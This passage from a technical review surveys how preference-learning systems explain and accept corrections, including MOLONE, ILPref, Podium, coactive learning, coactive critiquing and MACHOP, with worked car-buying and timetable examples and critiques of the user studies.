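The papers on preference swaps, questionable explanations and the dialogue game report no tests on people. Belahcene and colleagues wrote in 2015 that an empirical validation "remains to be conducted", and suggested combining explanation with questions to the user. Ouerdane's 2026 lecture still listed this kind of interaction, in which both the user and the system can take the initiative, as a challenge. The lecture's experiments measure how many comparisons the method can explain and how quickly, but not whether people find the explanations convincing.

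MOLONE, another method for explaining comparisons, does have a small user study. *Comparative Explanations* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2025) presents it for preferential Bayesian optimisation, which searches for a good design when each test is expensive, as with batteries or new materials. The system repeatedly shows the user two candidates, asks which is better, and uses the answers to decide what to test next. It learns two Gaussian processes, one that predicts a design's outcomes from its settings and one that predicts how much the user will like those outcomes.

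For each pair of candidates, MOLONE works as follows.

1. It samples designs close to each candidate.
2. It measures how strongly the predicted outcomes react to each setting, and how strongly the predicted preference reacts to each outcome.
3. It compares these measures of importance between the two candidates.
4. It displays a table with the headings "Why?" and "Why not?". Settings and outcomes that are more important for a candidate than for its rival count as reasons for choosing it, and less important ones as reasons against.

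The table does not recommend either candidate, because Chakraborty and colleagues want users to weigh the reasons themselves. However, an outcome can strongly affect the predicted preference near a candidate because the candidate does badly on it, and the table would still list that outcome under "Why?". A swap is clearer because it shows what the user gains and gives up.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method with simulated users on three standard optimisation problems, with 40 runs of 32 comparisons each. A simulated user who followed the explanations did about as well as one who always chose correctly. This user also did better than users who made 6, 8 or 10 mistakes, except on one problem, where the user with 6 mistakes did equally well.

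Five AI researchers with master's degrees then took part. They worked on an artificial problem with five settings and four outcomes, where the goal was to maximise the first three outcomes. They made ten choices without explanations and then ten with them. They reached an average utility of 1.69 without explanations and 1.83 with them, the latter the same as the simulated user who made no mistakes. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant and conclude that explanations speed up convergence.

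The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Although the paper calls the comparison "between-group", everyone first did the task without explanations, so practice could account for some or all of the gain. The reported test statistics also seem too extreme for five values per condition, so the analysis probably treated several measurements from each person as independent.

The researchers told participants what to prefer, as in the robot study by Kompatscher and colleagues, so the result does not show whether explanations help people express their own preferences. Because participants could only choose between the two candidates and could not reject a reason in the table, the study did not test whether disputing an explanation improves the model.

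## Letting the user correct the model directly

When a user disputes a step in an explanation, the system must work out which part of the model to change. ILPref avoids this problem by letting the user edit the list directly. In the demonstration, the user wants buying price above the number of persons and a medium price above a low one. ILPref treats each edit as a hard constraint, so the next list must satisfy both, no matter how many recorded choices it then mispredicts.

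A learner can enforce such edits easily. Moussa and Liu's exact method builds lists from the top down, so for the first edit the program only has to avoid adding the number of persons before buying price. For the second, it skips every order of prices that puts low above medium. A greedy learner can follow the same two rules. Both rules leave fewer lists to search, so the edits don't make learning any harder, but the best remaining list may fit the user's choices badly.

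### What two edits cost

The six choices from the earlier example show how this happens. For each comparison, the table gives the value the buyer chose over the one they rejected. It omits make, which does not affect the results below.

| | Body type | Price | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minivan over sedan | same | same |
| 2 | minivan over sport | high over low | manual over automatic |
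| 3 | sedan over sport | same | automatic over manual |
| 4 | same | medium over high | same |
| 5 | same | medium over low | same |
| 6 | minivan over sedan | low over medium | manual over automatic |

The learned list had body type first and price second, and it fitted all six choices. Suppose the buyer says that price matters more than body type (statement A) and drags price to the top. Price now decides comparisons 2, 4, 5 and 6. As before, the best order of prices is medium, high, low, which gets all of these right except comparison 6. Body type still decides comparisons 1 and 3 correctly, so the new list fits five of the six choices.

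The new list also ranks a high price above a low one, because the buyer chose an expensive minivan over a cheap sports car in comparison 2, and with price at the top of the list, the learner has to explain that choice by price. The buyer objects that low beats high (statement B). The best list that satisfies both statements fits only four choices. It contradicts the buyer's choices in comparisons 2 and 6 if medium remains the best price, or in 2 and 5 if low becomes the best.

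Statement B on its own would not have made the model mismatch any of the user's choices, because the order of low and high prices was only an arbitrary tie-break while body type was at the top. It causes a mismatch with one choice only once price is at the top. A program therefore can't calculate in advance a fixed number of mismatches for each possible edit, and would have to recalculate them after every change.

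How many choices the corrected list breaks also depends on how literally the program takes the buyer's words. Strictly, "price matters more than body type" only requires price to be somewhere above body type. An exact learner could satisfy this by putting transmission first (manual over automatic), then price (medium, low, high), then body type. This list obeys both statements and fits five choices, breaking only comparison 3. But the buyer never mentioned transmission and would probably think putting it first was a mistake. It is safer to record what the buyer did on the screen, which was to put price first. In what follows, A means that price comes first.

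### Giving the edits a weight

With soft constraints, the learner can reject an edit that contradicts too many choices. Suppose a list earns 1 point for each choice it fits, *a* points for satisfying A, and *b* points for satisfying B. These are the best lists for each combination worth considering.

| List | Edits obeyed | Choices fitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body type, then price (medium, low, high) | B | 6 | 6 + b |
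| Price (medium, high, low), then body type | A | 5 | 5 + a |
| Price (medium, low, high), then body type | A and B | 4 | 4 + a + b |

The last list scores higher than the first only if *a* is more than 2, and higher than the second only if *b* is more than 1. If both weights are 1.5, the lists total 7.5, 6.5 and 7, so the learner chooses the first, which follows B but not A. The buyer stated both with equal conviction, but would see price return to second place.

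A designer could set the weights by estimating how often choices and statements are wrong. Suppose the buyer's choices contradict their real preferences 15% of the time, the error rate in Moussa and Liu's simulations. If errors are independent and all lists are equally likely at the start, a statement that is right with probability *p* should count for

ln(p / (1 − p)) / ln(0.85 / 0.15)

choices. A statement that is right 85% of the time then counts for exactly one choice, and one that is right 97% of the time counts for about two. The learner should therefore put price first only if such statements are right more than 97% of the time. If only 5% of choices were errors, the threshold would rise to 99.7%. Hard constraints amount to assuming that users are never wrong about themselves.

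A fixed weight also loses influence as choices accumulate. A weight of 3 is decisive for this buyer, but after a hundred comparisons, a list that ignores the edit wins if it fits just four more choices than one that follows it. That is reasonable if the choices are informative, but a user who made the edit early may not understand why it has stopped working.

Soft constraints are common in related systems. Wojtowicz and colleagues turn users' edits into a statistical prior, which the users' choices can outweigh. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011) recommends soft constraints partly because users need to be able to add and remove preferences at every round. If each preference is a separate term in a sum, the user can remove one without changing the others.

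The user could also decide how strict each correction should be. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), users set soft and hard limits on outcomes, such as a price they would like to stay under and one they refuse to exceed. In a user study, this method led to significantly better results than comparing pairs, but participants found it more complex. A behavioural measure of their confidence was not significantly higher than with the other methods until the fourth consecutive trial. The study is only indirect evidence about editing a list, because the limits apply to outcomes rather than to parts of a preference model.

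### Whether to believe the choices or the statement

The weights depend on how well people know their own preferences. Morris, Carlson and colleagues measured this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), for choices much like the car buyer's. In each of three studies, about 240 people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, described by nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to their choices.

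The reports were surprisingly accurate. The correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. For homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those participants were excluded.

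Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to someone else and paid that observer for guessing the weights accurately. The observers did worse than the people who made the choices, with correlations lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This supports asking users for corrections, because people seem to know things about their preferences that others can't easily work out from their choices.

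The study does not support obeying every correction, though. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics that the researchers measured reliably predicted it. People were also less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% correctly reported which of three common shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% for guessing. The researchers also told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing and asked for their reports right after 100 choices, whereas a car buyer who has made six choices has much less experience to draw on.

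### Showing the user the conflict

When a buyer's answers conflict, the program can show the buyer the conflict instead of choosing which answer to accept: "You put price first and rank medium prices above low ones, but you chose a low-priced minivan over a medium-priced sedan. Which of these would you change?"

*Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model* (Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues, 2002) describes how to find the sets of statements a user could withdraw to resolve a contradiction in a multicriteria decision aiding (MCDA) model. The method applies when each statement is a linear constraint on the model's parameters, as in an additive utility. When a new statement contradicts earlier ones, the user can always withdraw the new one. An integer program finds the alternatives by searching for the smallest set of earlier statements whose removal would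 resolve the conflict. It then rules out that set and searches again, until the sets exceed a size limit.

In a numerical example from Mousseau and colleagues, an eighth constraint contradicts the first seven. The user can drop the eighth, or keep it and drop the first and second, the second and third, or the third through sixth. They include these larger sets because a user may prefer to give up two unimportant constraints rather than one important one.

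The same idea works for the car buyer's list. If the buyer withdraws no more than two items, there are four ways to make the choices and statements consistent:

- withdraw "price comes first";
- withdraw "low beats high" and comparison 6;
- withdraw comparisons 2 and 6;
- withdraw comparisons 2 and 5.

A buyer might remember choosing the car in comparison 2 because they dislike sports cars, realise that body type matters more to them than they had thought, and pick the first option. Another buyer might decide that their choices in comparisons 2 and 6 were careless. Both buyers would have made the same six choices, so the program needs the buyer's answer to tell the two cases apart.

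CP-nets need a different calculation. In *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026) study a more general language that includes CP-nets. They prove that finding the fewest statements to discard is NP-complete, even when the program already has the full graph of how the statements rank the alternatives. They solve the problem with integer programming. They also consider a second goal, removing as few of the implied rankings as possible. In tests on artificial preferences, discarding the fewest statements usually came close to achieving both goals. They aim to reconcile several people's preferences, but the same calculation could apply to one person's contradictory statements.

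Even the smallest set may be the wrong one. In the earlier circle of four preferences about makes and transmissions, withdrawing any one of them would restore consistency, but only the user can know which was wrong.

How people respond to such conflicts is less clear. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which general rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow. One rule was that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. On average, about 85% of participants accepted each rule, while about 10% accepted deliberately unreasonable versions. The participants then made choices, and the researchers showed them any that broke a rule they had accepted. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do some of both or leave the conflict alone.

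People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of the conflicts, dropped the rule in 13%, and left just over a third unresolved. If car buyers behaved similarly, they would keep their statements more often than their choices, but the learner would still need weights for the unresolved conflicts.

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) casts doubt on how general this result is. The researchers reanalysed the data and ran a preregistered replication with 451 people. They found evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, the one about A, B and C and one about removing an option that nobody chose. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out. A conflict between "price comes first" and one choice of car is fairly easy to see, but a conflict among several rows of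 a CP-net might not be. Neither study asked people about a learned model of their own preferences.

### Podium's soft corrections

Podium, the prototype that learns weights from rows that users drag into order, makes every constraint soft. Wall and colleagues did this because a user's constraints may be impossible to satisfy together, and they thought getting no model would frustrate people.

When the user presses "Compute Weights", Podium turns every pair of marked rows into a training example, made up of the differences between the two rows and a label for which one ranks higher. Suppose team X averages 30 points and 150 rushing yards a game, and team Y averages 25 points and 200 yards. If the user puts X above Y, the differences are 5 points and −50 yards. The weights fit this example if 5 times the weight for points, minus 50 times the weight for yards, is greater than zero.

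A ranking support vector machine then finds the weights. In its standard form, it minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ, subject to w · (dᵢ − dⱼ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0

for every pair in which the user put row i above row j. Here w is the list of weights, dᵢ contains the values in row i, and ξᵢⱼ measures how far the weights fall short of ranking the pair clearly in the user's order. The first term keeps the weights small, and C sets the penalty for falling short. Because the penalty is finite, the program can break one pair if that lets it fit others better.

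Podium needs at least five marked rows, which form ten pairs. If the user has marked fewer, it adds neighbouring rows, on the assumption that a user who drops a row between two others has compared it with both. Wall and colleagues say they don't know whether users make those comparisons, so some of the examples may reflect judgments the user didn't make.

After seeing the weights, the user can correct them in three ways.

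1. Drag or mark more rows, which adds more pairs.
2. Click an arrow beside an attribute to ask for a higher or lower weight.
3. Drag the bar that shows the weight.

The up arrow adds one artificial example in which a row ranks above another that is one unit lower on the attribute and otherwise identical. This is an "other things equal" statement like those in a CP-net. The down arrow adds the opposite example, which pushes the weight towards negative values rather than towards zero. A car buyer who clicked it because horsepower didn't matter to them would in effect be asking for a weaker engine.

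To make an attribute irrelevant, the user could drag its bar to zero and press "Rank", which applies the displayed weights to the table. But pressing "Compute Weights" again replaces the dragged weight, because it is not a training example. The arrows carry over into the next round of learning, but each adds only one example, whereas ranking five rows produces 10 pairs and ranking fourteen produces 91. An arrow therefore tends to matter less as the user ranks more rows.

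Wall and colleagues illustrate these corrections with Grace, the football fan mentioned earlier. She drags Georgia and Florida State near the top of the 128 teams, Auburn a little lower, and Georgia Tech and New Mexico State below them. Podium's new ranking keeps the five teams in that order.

| | First ranking | After Grace's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 5 | 5 |
| Florida State | 50 | 49 |
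| Auburn | 56 | 58 |
| Georgia Tech | 96 | 89 |
| New Mexico State | 125 | 125 |
| Weight of rushing average (attack) | −1% | 7% |

Grace notices that the rushing average has a weight of −1%, which would mean that gaining fewer yards makes a team better, so she clicks the up arrow. She also marks Alabama, which Podium has ranked fourth, to confirm that it belongs above Georgia. When she recomputes the weights, the one for rushing average rises to 7%, the others shift slightly, and Alabama stays fourth.

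The arrow may not have caused the whole change, because marking Alabama added five more pairs at the same time. The example also shows a limit of learning from pairs. Grace had put Florida State near the top, but it ended up around 50th. Podium does not treat this as a broken constraint, because its examples record only which of two teams is better, not how high either should rank. Grace is invented, so the example can't show whether real users would notice a weight with the wrong sign.

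### Arguing with the model

Wall and colleagues also asked four experts in information visualisation to rank films with Podium and think aloud as they worked. All four found the approach very useful and said it made them reflect on their preferences. They liked a column that shows each marked row's new position beside the position the user gave it, so users can see which of their constraints the model has broken. One participant liked being able to adjust the weights by hand as well as have the system compute them.

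Users reacted in different ways when the model did not match their views. One doubted its accuracy, while two looked in the data for reasons it might be right. Another found that one film kept returning to the top of the ranking, and compared this to "having an argument with the model".

Soft constraints make such arguments likely. If a user's other rankings outweigh the position of one film, the system will break that constraint every time it recomputes, unless the user adds new evidence. A hard constraint would keep the film down, but the model would then fit the other rankings less well. Podium's column shows the user that a constraint is broken, but not which others conflict with it. A list of conflicts like the one Mousseau and colleagues compute would show the user which constraints they could change.

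One participant concluded from the weights that she had a subconscious preference for newer films. She may have learned something about herself or believed a wrong inference, and the session had no independent measure of her preferences to check against. Wall and colleagues acknowledge that the model can fit poorly when people rank only a few rows.

Some participants' rankings did not reflect their preferences. Two participants placed films they hadn't seen lower in the table, which the system would treat as dislike. Another wanted to rank films as ties when she didn't know which was better. Buttons for "no opinion" and "equally good" would keep such guesses out of the training data. A car buyer comparing unfamiliar cars would need them too.

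### What people say without being asked

ILPref and Podium each accept only the few kinds of correction their designers chose. In an early study, *Beyond Feature Relevance*, Gajos instead asked people to choose between pairs of digital cameras and explain their choices in their own words. He found seven kinds of explanation. The last column of the table adds how the model families described earlier could use each one.

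| Kind of explanation | Example | How a model could use it |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant feature | "I hate AA batteries" | Move a value down the order |
| A combination of features | "I love Nikon SLRs" | Make the order of brands depend on the type of camera |
| A feature found only in the description | A touch screen | Add a new attribute first |
| A threshold | "one is too cheap, the other too expensive" | Put the middle price range first |
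| A general preference, other things equal | "I like Nikon over Canon" | Add a row to a CP-net, or reorder values |
| A hypothetical choice | Would take the Pentax if the prices were equal | Add another comparison |
| A trade-off | "Resolution and size matter but the price is too steep" | Constrain the weights of an additive utility |

ILPref's editor could handle some of these by reordering values, but not the combinations, trade-offs or missing features. It also lets users change the order of importance of the attributes, but none of the seven does this. The trade-offs come closest, but they concern particular cameras rather than a general order. This may be because participants were explaining individual choices and had no list of attributes to disagree with. Still, it suggests that "price matters more than body type" is a less natural correction than "I didn't want a sports car". A program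 could accept the second kind and work out which parts of the list to change.

Gajos then added the explanations to the training data as artificial examples, much like those that Podium's arrows create. Explanations that gave combinations, thresholds, general preferences or hypothetical choices each improved predictions modestly but consistently, and by more than explanations that only named a relevant feature. He gives no figures and describes the results as a pilot. He also says that artificial examples are a relatively ineffective way to use this kind of feedback, so a better method might have produced larger gains. The participants never saw what the program had learned, so the study does not show that people can find and fix a model's errors.

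## Learning from improved and criticised suggestions

Some systems let users correct a suggestion instead of the preference model. They suggest a complete solution, the user changes it or objects to it, and an algorithm adjusts the model, which the user does not see.

This suits problems in which the program has to build its suggestions. A student's timetable, for example, must fit room bookings, lecturers' hours and course requirements. These rule out most combinations of times, and there is no list of the rest. *Constructive Preference Elicitation* (Dragone, Teso and Passerini, 2018) surveys methods for the task named in its title, which is learning a person's preferences in such problems. Other examples include furniture layouts, travel plans and computer configurations.

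The model is usually a weighted sum of features. A feature is any quantity the program can calculate from a complete solution, such as the number of early starts in a timetable. This sum can express more than the additive utilities described earlier, because one feature can depend on several attributes. An optimiser finds the feasible solution with the highest score, the user reacts to it, and the program adjusts the weights in response.

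### Small improvements

In coactive learning, the user answers each suggestion with a slightly better solution, which does not have to be the best one. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, introduced the method with a very simple update rule:

new weights = old weights + features of the improved solution − features of the suggested one.

Suppose the timetable program uses three features, and its current weights are 1 for each free day, 0 for each early start and −1 for each idle hour between classes. Here are four of the many feasible timetables.

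| Timetable | Free days | Early starts | Idle hours | Score at first | After one correction | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The program suggests A. The student moves one early class to the afternoon and returns B. B differs from A by 0 free days, −1 early starts and +1 idle hours, so the weights change from (1, 0, −1) to (1, −1, 0). C and D now tie for first place, and neither has any early starts, although the student removed only one.

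The update also raised the weight for idle hours, as if the student had wanted an extra one, when the student had only accepted it to avoid an early start. C and D now score equally, so the program may suggest C. If the student then closes a gap and returns D, which has one idle hour fewer, the weights become (1, −1, −1) and D scores highest. The rule relies on later corrections to undo such side effects.

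### What the regret bound guarantees

Shivaswamy and Joachims measure success by regret, the difference in value to the user between the best feasible solution and the suggested one. They prove that the average regret over T suggestions is at most

2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T) + (1 / αT) Σ ξₜ.

Here w\* are the user's true weights, and R is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors. Each correction should close at least a fraction α of the gap between the suggestion and the best solution, and ξₜ measures how far correction t falls short of that.

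Suppose the student's true weights are 1, −3 and −1, and D is the best feasible timetable. A is then worth −9 to the student, B −7 and D −1. Changing A to B recovers 2 of the 8 points between A and D, so α is 0.25 for that correction. The algorithm doesn't need this value as an input.

If every correction is good enough, the second term disappears, and quadrupling the number of suggestions halves the bound. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no other algorithm can improve on this rate in general. If the user keeps making mistakes of the same average size, the second term does not shrink, so the bound never reaches zero.

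The proof assumes that the user's preferences stay the same, that a weighted sum of the program's features can express them, and that the optimiser always finds the highest-scoring solution. It also concerns the suggestions rather than the weights. If every feasible timetable had exactly two idle hours, no correction could change the weight for idle hours, and the program could suggest perfect timetables even if that weight were completely wrong. A designer who wants to show users what the program has learned therefore can't rely on this guarantee.

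### Evidence for coactive learning

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether people's real behaviour contains usable improvements. In an earlier study, 16 students had each used Google to answer ten questions. Shivaswamy and Joachims took the results of the first query for each question and moved everything the student had clicked while answering that question to the top. Based on five assessors' relevance ratings, the new order was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. In most of the others, the order had not changed. The clicks were still informative for students who had unknowingly received the results in reverse order.

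This supports the assumption that users can supply improvements, at least in web search. But rearranging a timetable takes more work than clicking a link, and the students did not use a system trained on their clicks.

In their survey, Dragone and colleagues tested layouts with twenty simulated users and no human participants. A program placed tables in a room, using features such as the largest and smallest distances between tables, and the simulated users returned layouts that recovered a fifth of the remaining gap. The median average regret fell to 0.04 after about 50 suggestions, whether there were six, eight or ten tables. With more tables, the optimiser became too slow for a live conversation, and stopping it early made the suggestions somewhat worse.

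*No more ready-made deals*, a 2018 conference paper, applies the method to a commercial configuration problem in which customers assemble a bundle of telephone and media services. Users give similar feedback when they edit text drafted by a language model. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares several ways of learning from such edits and finds that none is always best. A combination of them worked best in its two test domains, but the paper leaves a study with people to future work.

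### When a feature is missing

Some corrections contradict each other whatever weights the program uses. Suppose the student moves Monday's only class from 8 am to 2 pm, and a few suggestions later moves Friday's only class from 2 pm to 8 am. Neither correction changes the number of free days or idle hours, so removing Monday's early start requires a negative weight for early starts, while adding one on Friday requires a positive weight. The update rule subtracts 1 from the weight and then adds it back, so the two corrections cancel out.

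The student made both corrections for the same reason, to catch a train home at noon on Fridays. If the program adds the feature "Friday's classes end by noon", weights of −1 for early starts and 2 for the new feature fit both corrections. An editor that only changes weights or reorders attributes could not repair this fault, because the original model has no feature that represents the student's reason.

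Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2017), in *Coactive Critiquing*, add this repair to coactive learning. After each correction, their algorithm works as follows.

1. Store the suggested solution and the improved one as a pair.
2. Check whether any set of weights would score the improved solution higher in every stored pair.
3. If none would, ask the user why the latest improvement is better.
4. Turn the answer into a new feature with a weight of zero.
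5. Update all the weights by the usual rule, including the new one.

The program must be able to calculate the new feature for any solution. Teso and colleagues assume that an interface, such as a form for combining attribute values, translates the user's answer into such a feature.

The check in the second step can't distinguish a missing feature from a careless correction. If the student had moved the Friday class by accident, the program would have asked for a reason that did not exist. One such mistake could also make the stored pairs permanently contradictory, and the program would then ask "why?" after every correction. Teso and colleagues say this did not happen in their experiments. They also tried a rule that estimated whether a contradiction came from a mistake or a missing feature, but it did not help.

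The regret bound still holds, with an extra term for the value the program misses because it lacks some of the user's features. Useful answers can reduce this term, but each one takes effort.

### How well asking "why" works

Teso and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated users per problem. In the first problem, a solution was a point on a 100 × 100 grid, and the features were 50 rectangles that a user might want the point to be inside or outside. Coactive critiquing started with two of these features. Ordinary coactive learning used a fixed share of them and could not add more.

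| Method | Features | Suggestions until the median user had an optimal solution |
|---|---|---|
| Coactive learning, all features | 50 | 11 |
| Coactive critiquing | 2 at first, about 30 at the end | 41 |
| Coactive learning, 20% to 80% of features | 10 to 40 | Never |

After 18 suggestions, coactive critiquing had acquired only 14 features but was already doing better than the version with 40, a random 80% of the features. A random selection can leave out a feature that matters to a particular user, while the questions focus on features that affect that user's corrections.

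The rule for when to ask also worked well. It led to better suggestions than asking after a random 75% of corrections, with fewer questions. Asking after every correction was slightly better still, but took about a third more questions than the rule.

The second problem was planning a trip through ten cities in the Trentino region of Italy, with 15 kinds of activity. The program started with 25 basic features, such as the time spent in each city, and could acquire 92 others, such as total cost or travelling time. From the 50th suggestion on, coactive critiquing did about as well as a version of coactive learning that had 60% of all the features, or about 75. Coactive critiquing had acquired about 20.

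These results show that the algorithm works if users can name their reasons. The simulated users could always do so, because the experiment drew each answer from the features that had contributed to the improvement, with more important features more likely to be chosen. Their preferences were also complete from the start, whereas Teso and colleagues designed the method partly for people who discover what they care about while looking at suggestions.

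### Choosing between two constructed solutions

Improving a solution can be hard when there are many feasibility rules. Moving one class may make it clash with another, and the student might have to rearrange half the week to fix it. *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces* (Dragone, Teso and Passerini, 2017) proposes the Choice Perceptron for such cases. The program builds two or more feasible solutions, and the user picks the best.

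With two solutions, the first is the one that scores highest under the current weights. The second maximises

(1 − γ) × score + γ × distance from the first solution,

where the distance adds up the differences in all the features. At question t, γ is 1/t. The first question therefore uses the most different solution available, whatever its score, while at the tenth question the score counts for 90%. After the choice, the weights move by a multiple of the difference between the chosen solution and the rejected one, or the average of the rejected ones if there are several.

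The regret guarantee resembles that of coactive learning. It holds even when users make mistakes, as long as they are more likely to choose a better solution than a worse one.

Dragone and colleagues tested the Choice Perceptron on simulated users. In the trip problem, offering three solutions gave clearly lower regret than offering two. Offering four was better than offering three for about the first 40 questions and then considerably worse, probably because the optimiser could not find good sets of four in the 20 seconds allowed. Their rule of thumb is to show four or five solutions when solutions are small and two or three when they are large, since large ones are also harder for people to compare.

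The user has to wait for the optimiser before every question. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning and Maximum Likelihood* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) avoids most of the delay by building a large pool of solutions in advance. The program sorts the pool into groups with similar features, picks two groups at random, and shows the most promising or uncertain solution from each. It calls the optimiser again only for the final recommendation.

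Defresne and colleagues also replace the update rule of the Choice Perceptron, which changes the weights just as much after an expected choice as after a surprising one. Their method estimates the probability of each choice, so a choice that already had a 90% chance under the current weights counts for only a tenth of a full step. On a computer configuration task and a routing problem, their method selected questions orders of magnitude faster than earlier constructive methods, needed fewer questions and found better solutions.

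### MACHOP and the Sudoku study

Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, found another weakness in the Choice Perceptron. Because γ falls so quickly, the second solution is soon little more than the runner-up under the current weights, and often plainly worse than the first. For example, the program might offer the student two timetables that are identical except for an extra idle hour in the second. Almost anyone would choose the first, so the program would learn nothing from the answer.

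The MACHOP method requires the second solution to be better than the first on at least one feature. This means specifying in advance whether higher or lower values of each feature are better, which is obvious for idle hours but not for features such as the number of evening classes.

MACHOP also varies which features the two solutions differ on. It gives each feature i a priority

uᵢ = qᵢ + 2√(log Q / Nᵢ),

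where Q is the number of questions so far and Nᵢ is the number in which the two solutions differed on that feature. The term qᵢ is the share of those Nᵢ questions in which the user chose the solution that was better on it. Suppose that after 20 questions, idle hours have differed in 16 pairs and the student chose the timetable with fewer of them 12 times. The priority of idle hours is 0.75 + 0.87 = 1.62, using natural logarithms. If free days have differed in only two pairs, and the student chose more free days once, their priority is 0.5 + 2.45 = 2.95. The next pair is therefore more likely to differ in free days, which the program has hardly tested.

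A third change rescales each feature by its larger value in the current pair, so features with large values do not dominate the update. With simulated users, the full method had about 80% less regret than the Choice Perceptron on Sudoku and a little over 75% less on another kind of logic puzzle.

Foschini and colleagues then tested both methods on 30 people, using explanations of single Sudoku steps as the solutions. Each explanation shows why a cell must contain a certain digit, using some of the digits already in the grid and some of the rules for rows, columns and blocks. The smallest explanation, with the fewest digits and rules, is a common default but not always the easiest to follow. In one example, an explanation with eight digits and one rule is easier than one with four digits and three rules.

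Participants answered up to 50 questions with each method. After 10, 30 and 50 questions, they went through the 56 steps of a new puzzle, choosing at each step between the smallest explanation and the one the learned weights ranked best. They could also say they had no preference.

| Questions answered | MACHOP: chose learned explanation | MACHOP: chose smallest | Choice Perceptron: chose learned explanation | Choice Perceptron: chose smallest |
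|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 52.2% | 16.2% | 63.3% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 10.8% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 13.2% | 38.8% | 42.5% |

After 30 questions, no participant chose the Choice Perceptron's explanations more often than MACHOP's. The difference is large and statistically significant, and the participants followed their own preferences, unlike those in the robot and optimisation studies described earlier. This is good evidence that the choice of questions matters to real users.

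The first row shows that after ten questions, both methods had made the explanations worse than the default, so a system that stopped there would have done better to keep the default. Participants also varied widely around the averages at 30 questions. Individual participants chose MACHOP's explanation in between 30% and 91% of steps.

The whole session involved about 400 choices and took 45 to 90 minutes, which few people would spend on a timetable. Participants never saw the weights or corrected them. The study shows that a hidden model can learn from people's choices between constructed solutions, but it does not test whether the model would have learned faster if participants had improved or criticised those solutions.

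### Correcting one part at a time

A large solution is hard to judge as a whole, so *Decomposition Strategies for Constructive Preference Elicitation* (Dragone, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) lets the user improve one part while the rest stays fixed. In a weekly training plan with 35 time slots, for example, an athlete would see and change a single day.

The user still needs some context. If the athlete wants variety from one day to the next, the display has to include the days before and after. For a property of the whole solution, such as the total cost of furnishing a hotel, a summary like "80% of the budget spent" may be enough. Working on parts also makes the optimiser much faster, because it rebuilds only one part at a time.

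The method guarantees only a local optimum, a solution that no change to a single part can improve. Suppose a hotel owner values two adjoining rooms at 5 points if both have wooden furniture, 8 if both have steel and 2 if they don't match. If both start with wooden furniture, switching just one room to steel lowers the value to 2, so the owner would approve each room in turn and never reach the steel design.

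Dragone and colleagues tested the method with 20 simulated users per problem. In the training problem, regret was very low after about 50 corrections. In a hotel with 15 rooms, regret fell by a factor of ten in about 100 corrections. The program confirms that it has reached a local optimum by going through all the parts twice without the user finding an improvement, which for the hotel means 30 approvals in a row.

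The claim of lower effort is based on an earlier finding that some people showed signs of overload on logic problems with only three variables. Changing one day is plausibly easier than changing a week, but Dragone and colleagues did not measure this with people. A user who has to make many more small corrections might not save any effort overall.

### Choosing, improving or criticising

The three kinds of feedback give the program different information.

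| | What the user does | What the program gets | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Picks the best of two to five solutions | One comparison for each rejected solution | Valid solutions are hard to build by hand |
| Improving | Changes the suggested solution | One comparison that the current weights did not predict | Solutions are easy to edit, as in layouts |
| Criticising | Gives a reason for a preference | A new feature | No weights can fit the corrections so far |

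An improvement tends to be more informative than a choice between two solutions. The program always suggests the solution with the highest score, so if the user improves on it, the weights are wrong or at best give both solutions the same score. A choice may only confirm what the weights already predicted. The user also chooses what to change, and will probably start with whatever is most annoying.

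Choosing is usually easier, but it can take many questions. Dragone and colleagues report that, in a test with simulated buyers and more than 700,000 possible computers, another choice-based method needed 50 to 70 questions on average to find a computer within 10% of the best. They say researchers usually consider choices from small sets the best balance between information and effort.

Nobody has established how many choices one improvement or one reason is worth. Teso and colleagues counted improvements and reasons separately because there is no accepted measure of the effort each takes. A designer could let users edit a suggestion when they see an easy fix and offer them a choice when they don't. The program should ask for reasons less often, since Dragone and colleagues warn in their survey that asking for explanations too early could annoy people. For the student, the best time to ask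 would be after the Friday correction, when the program has evidence that its features are not enough.

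## Describing the model in sentences the user can edit

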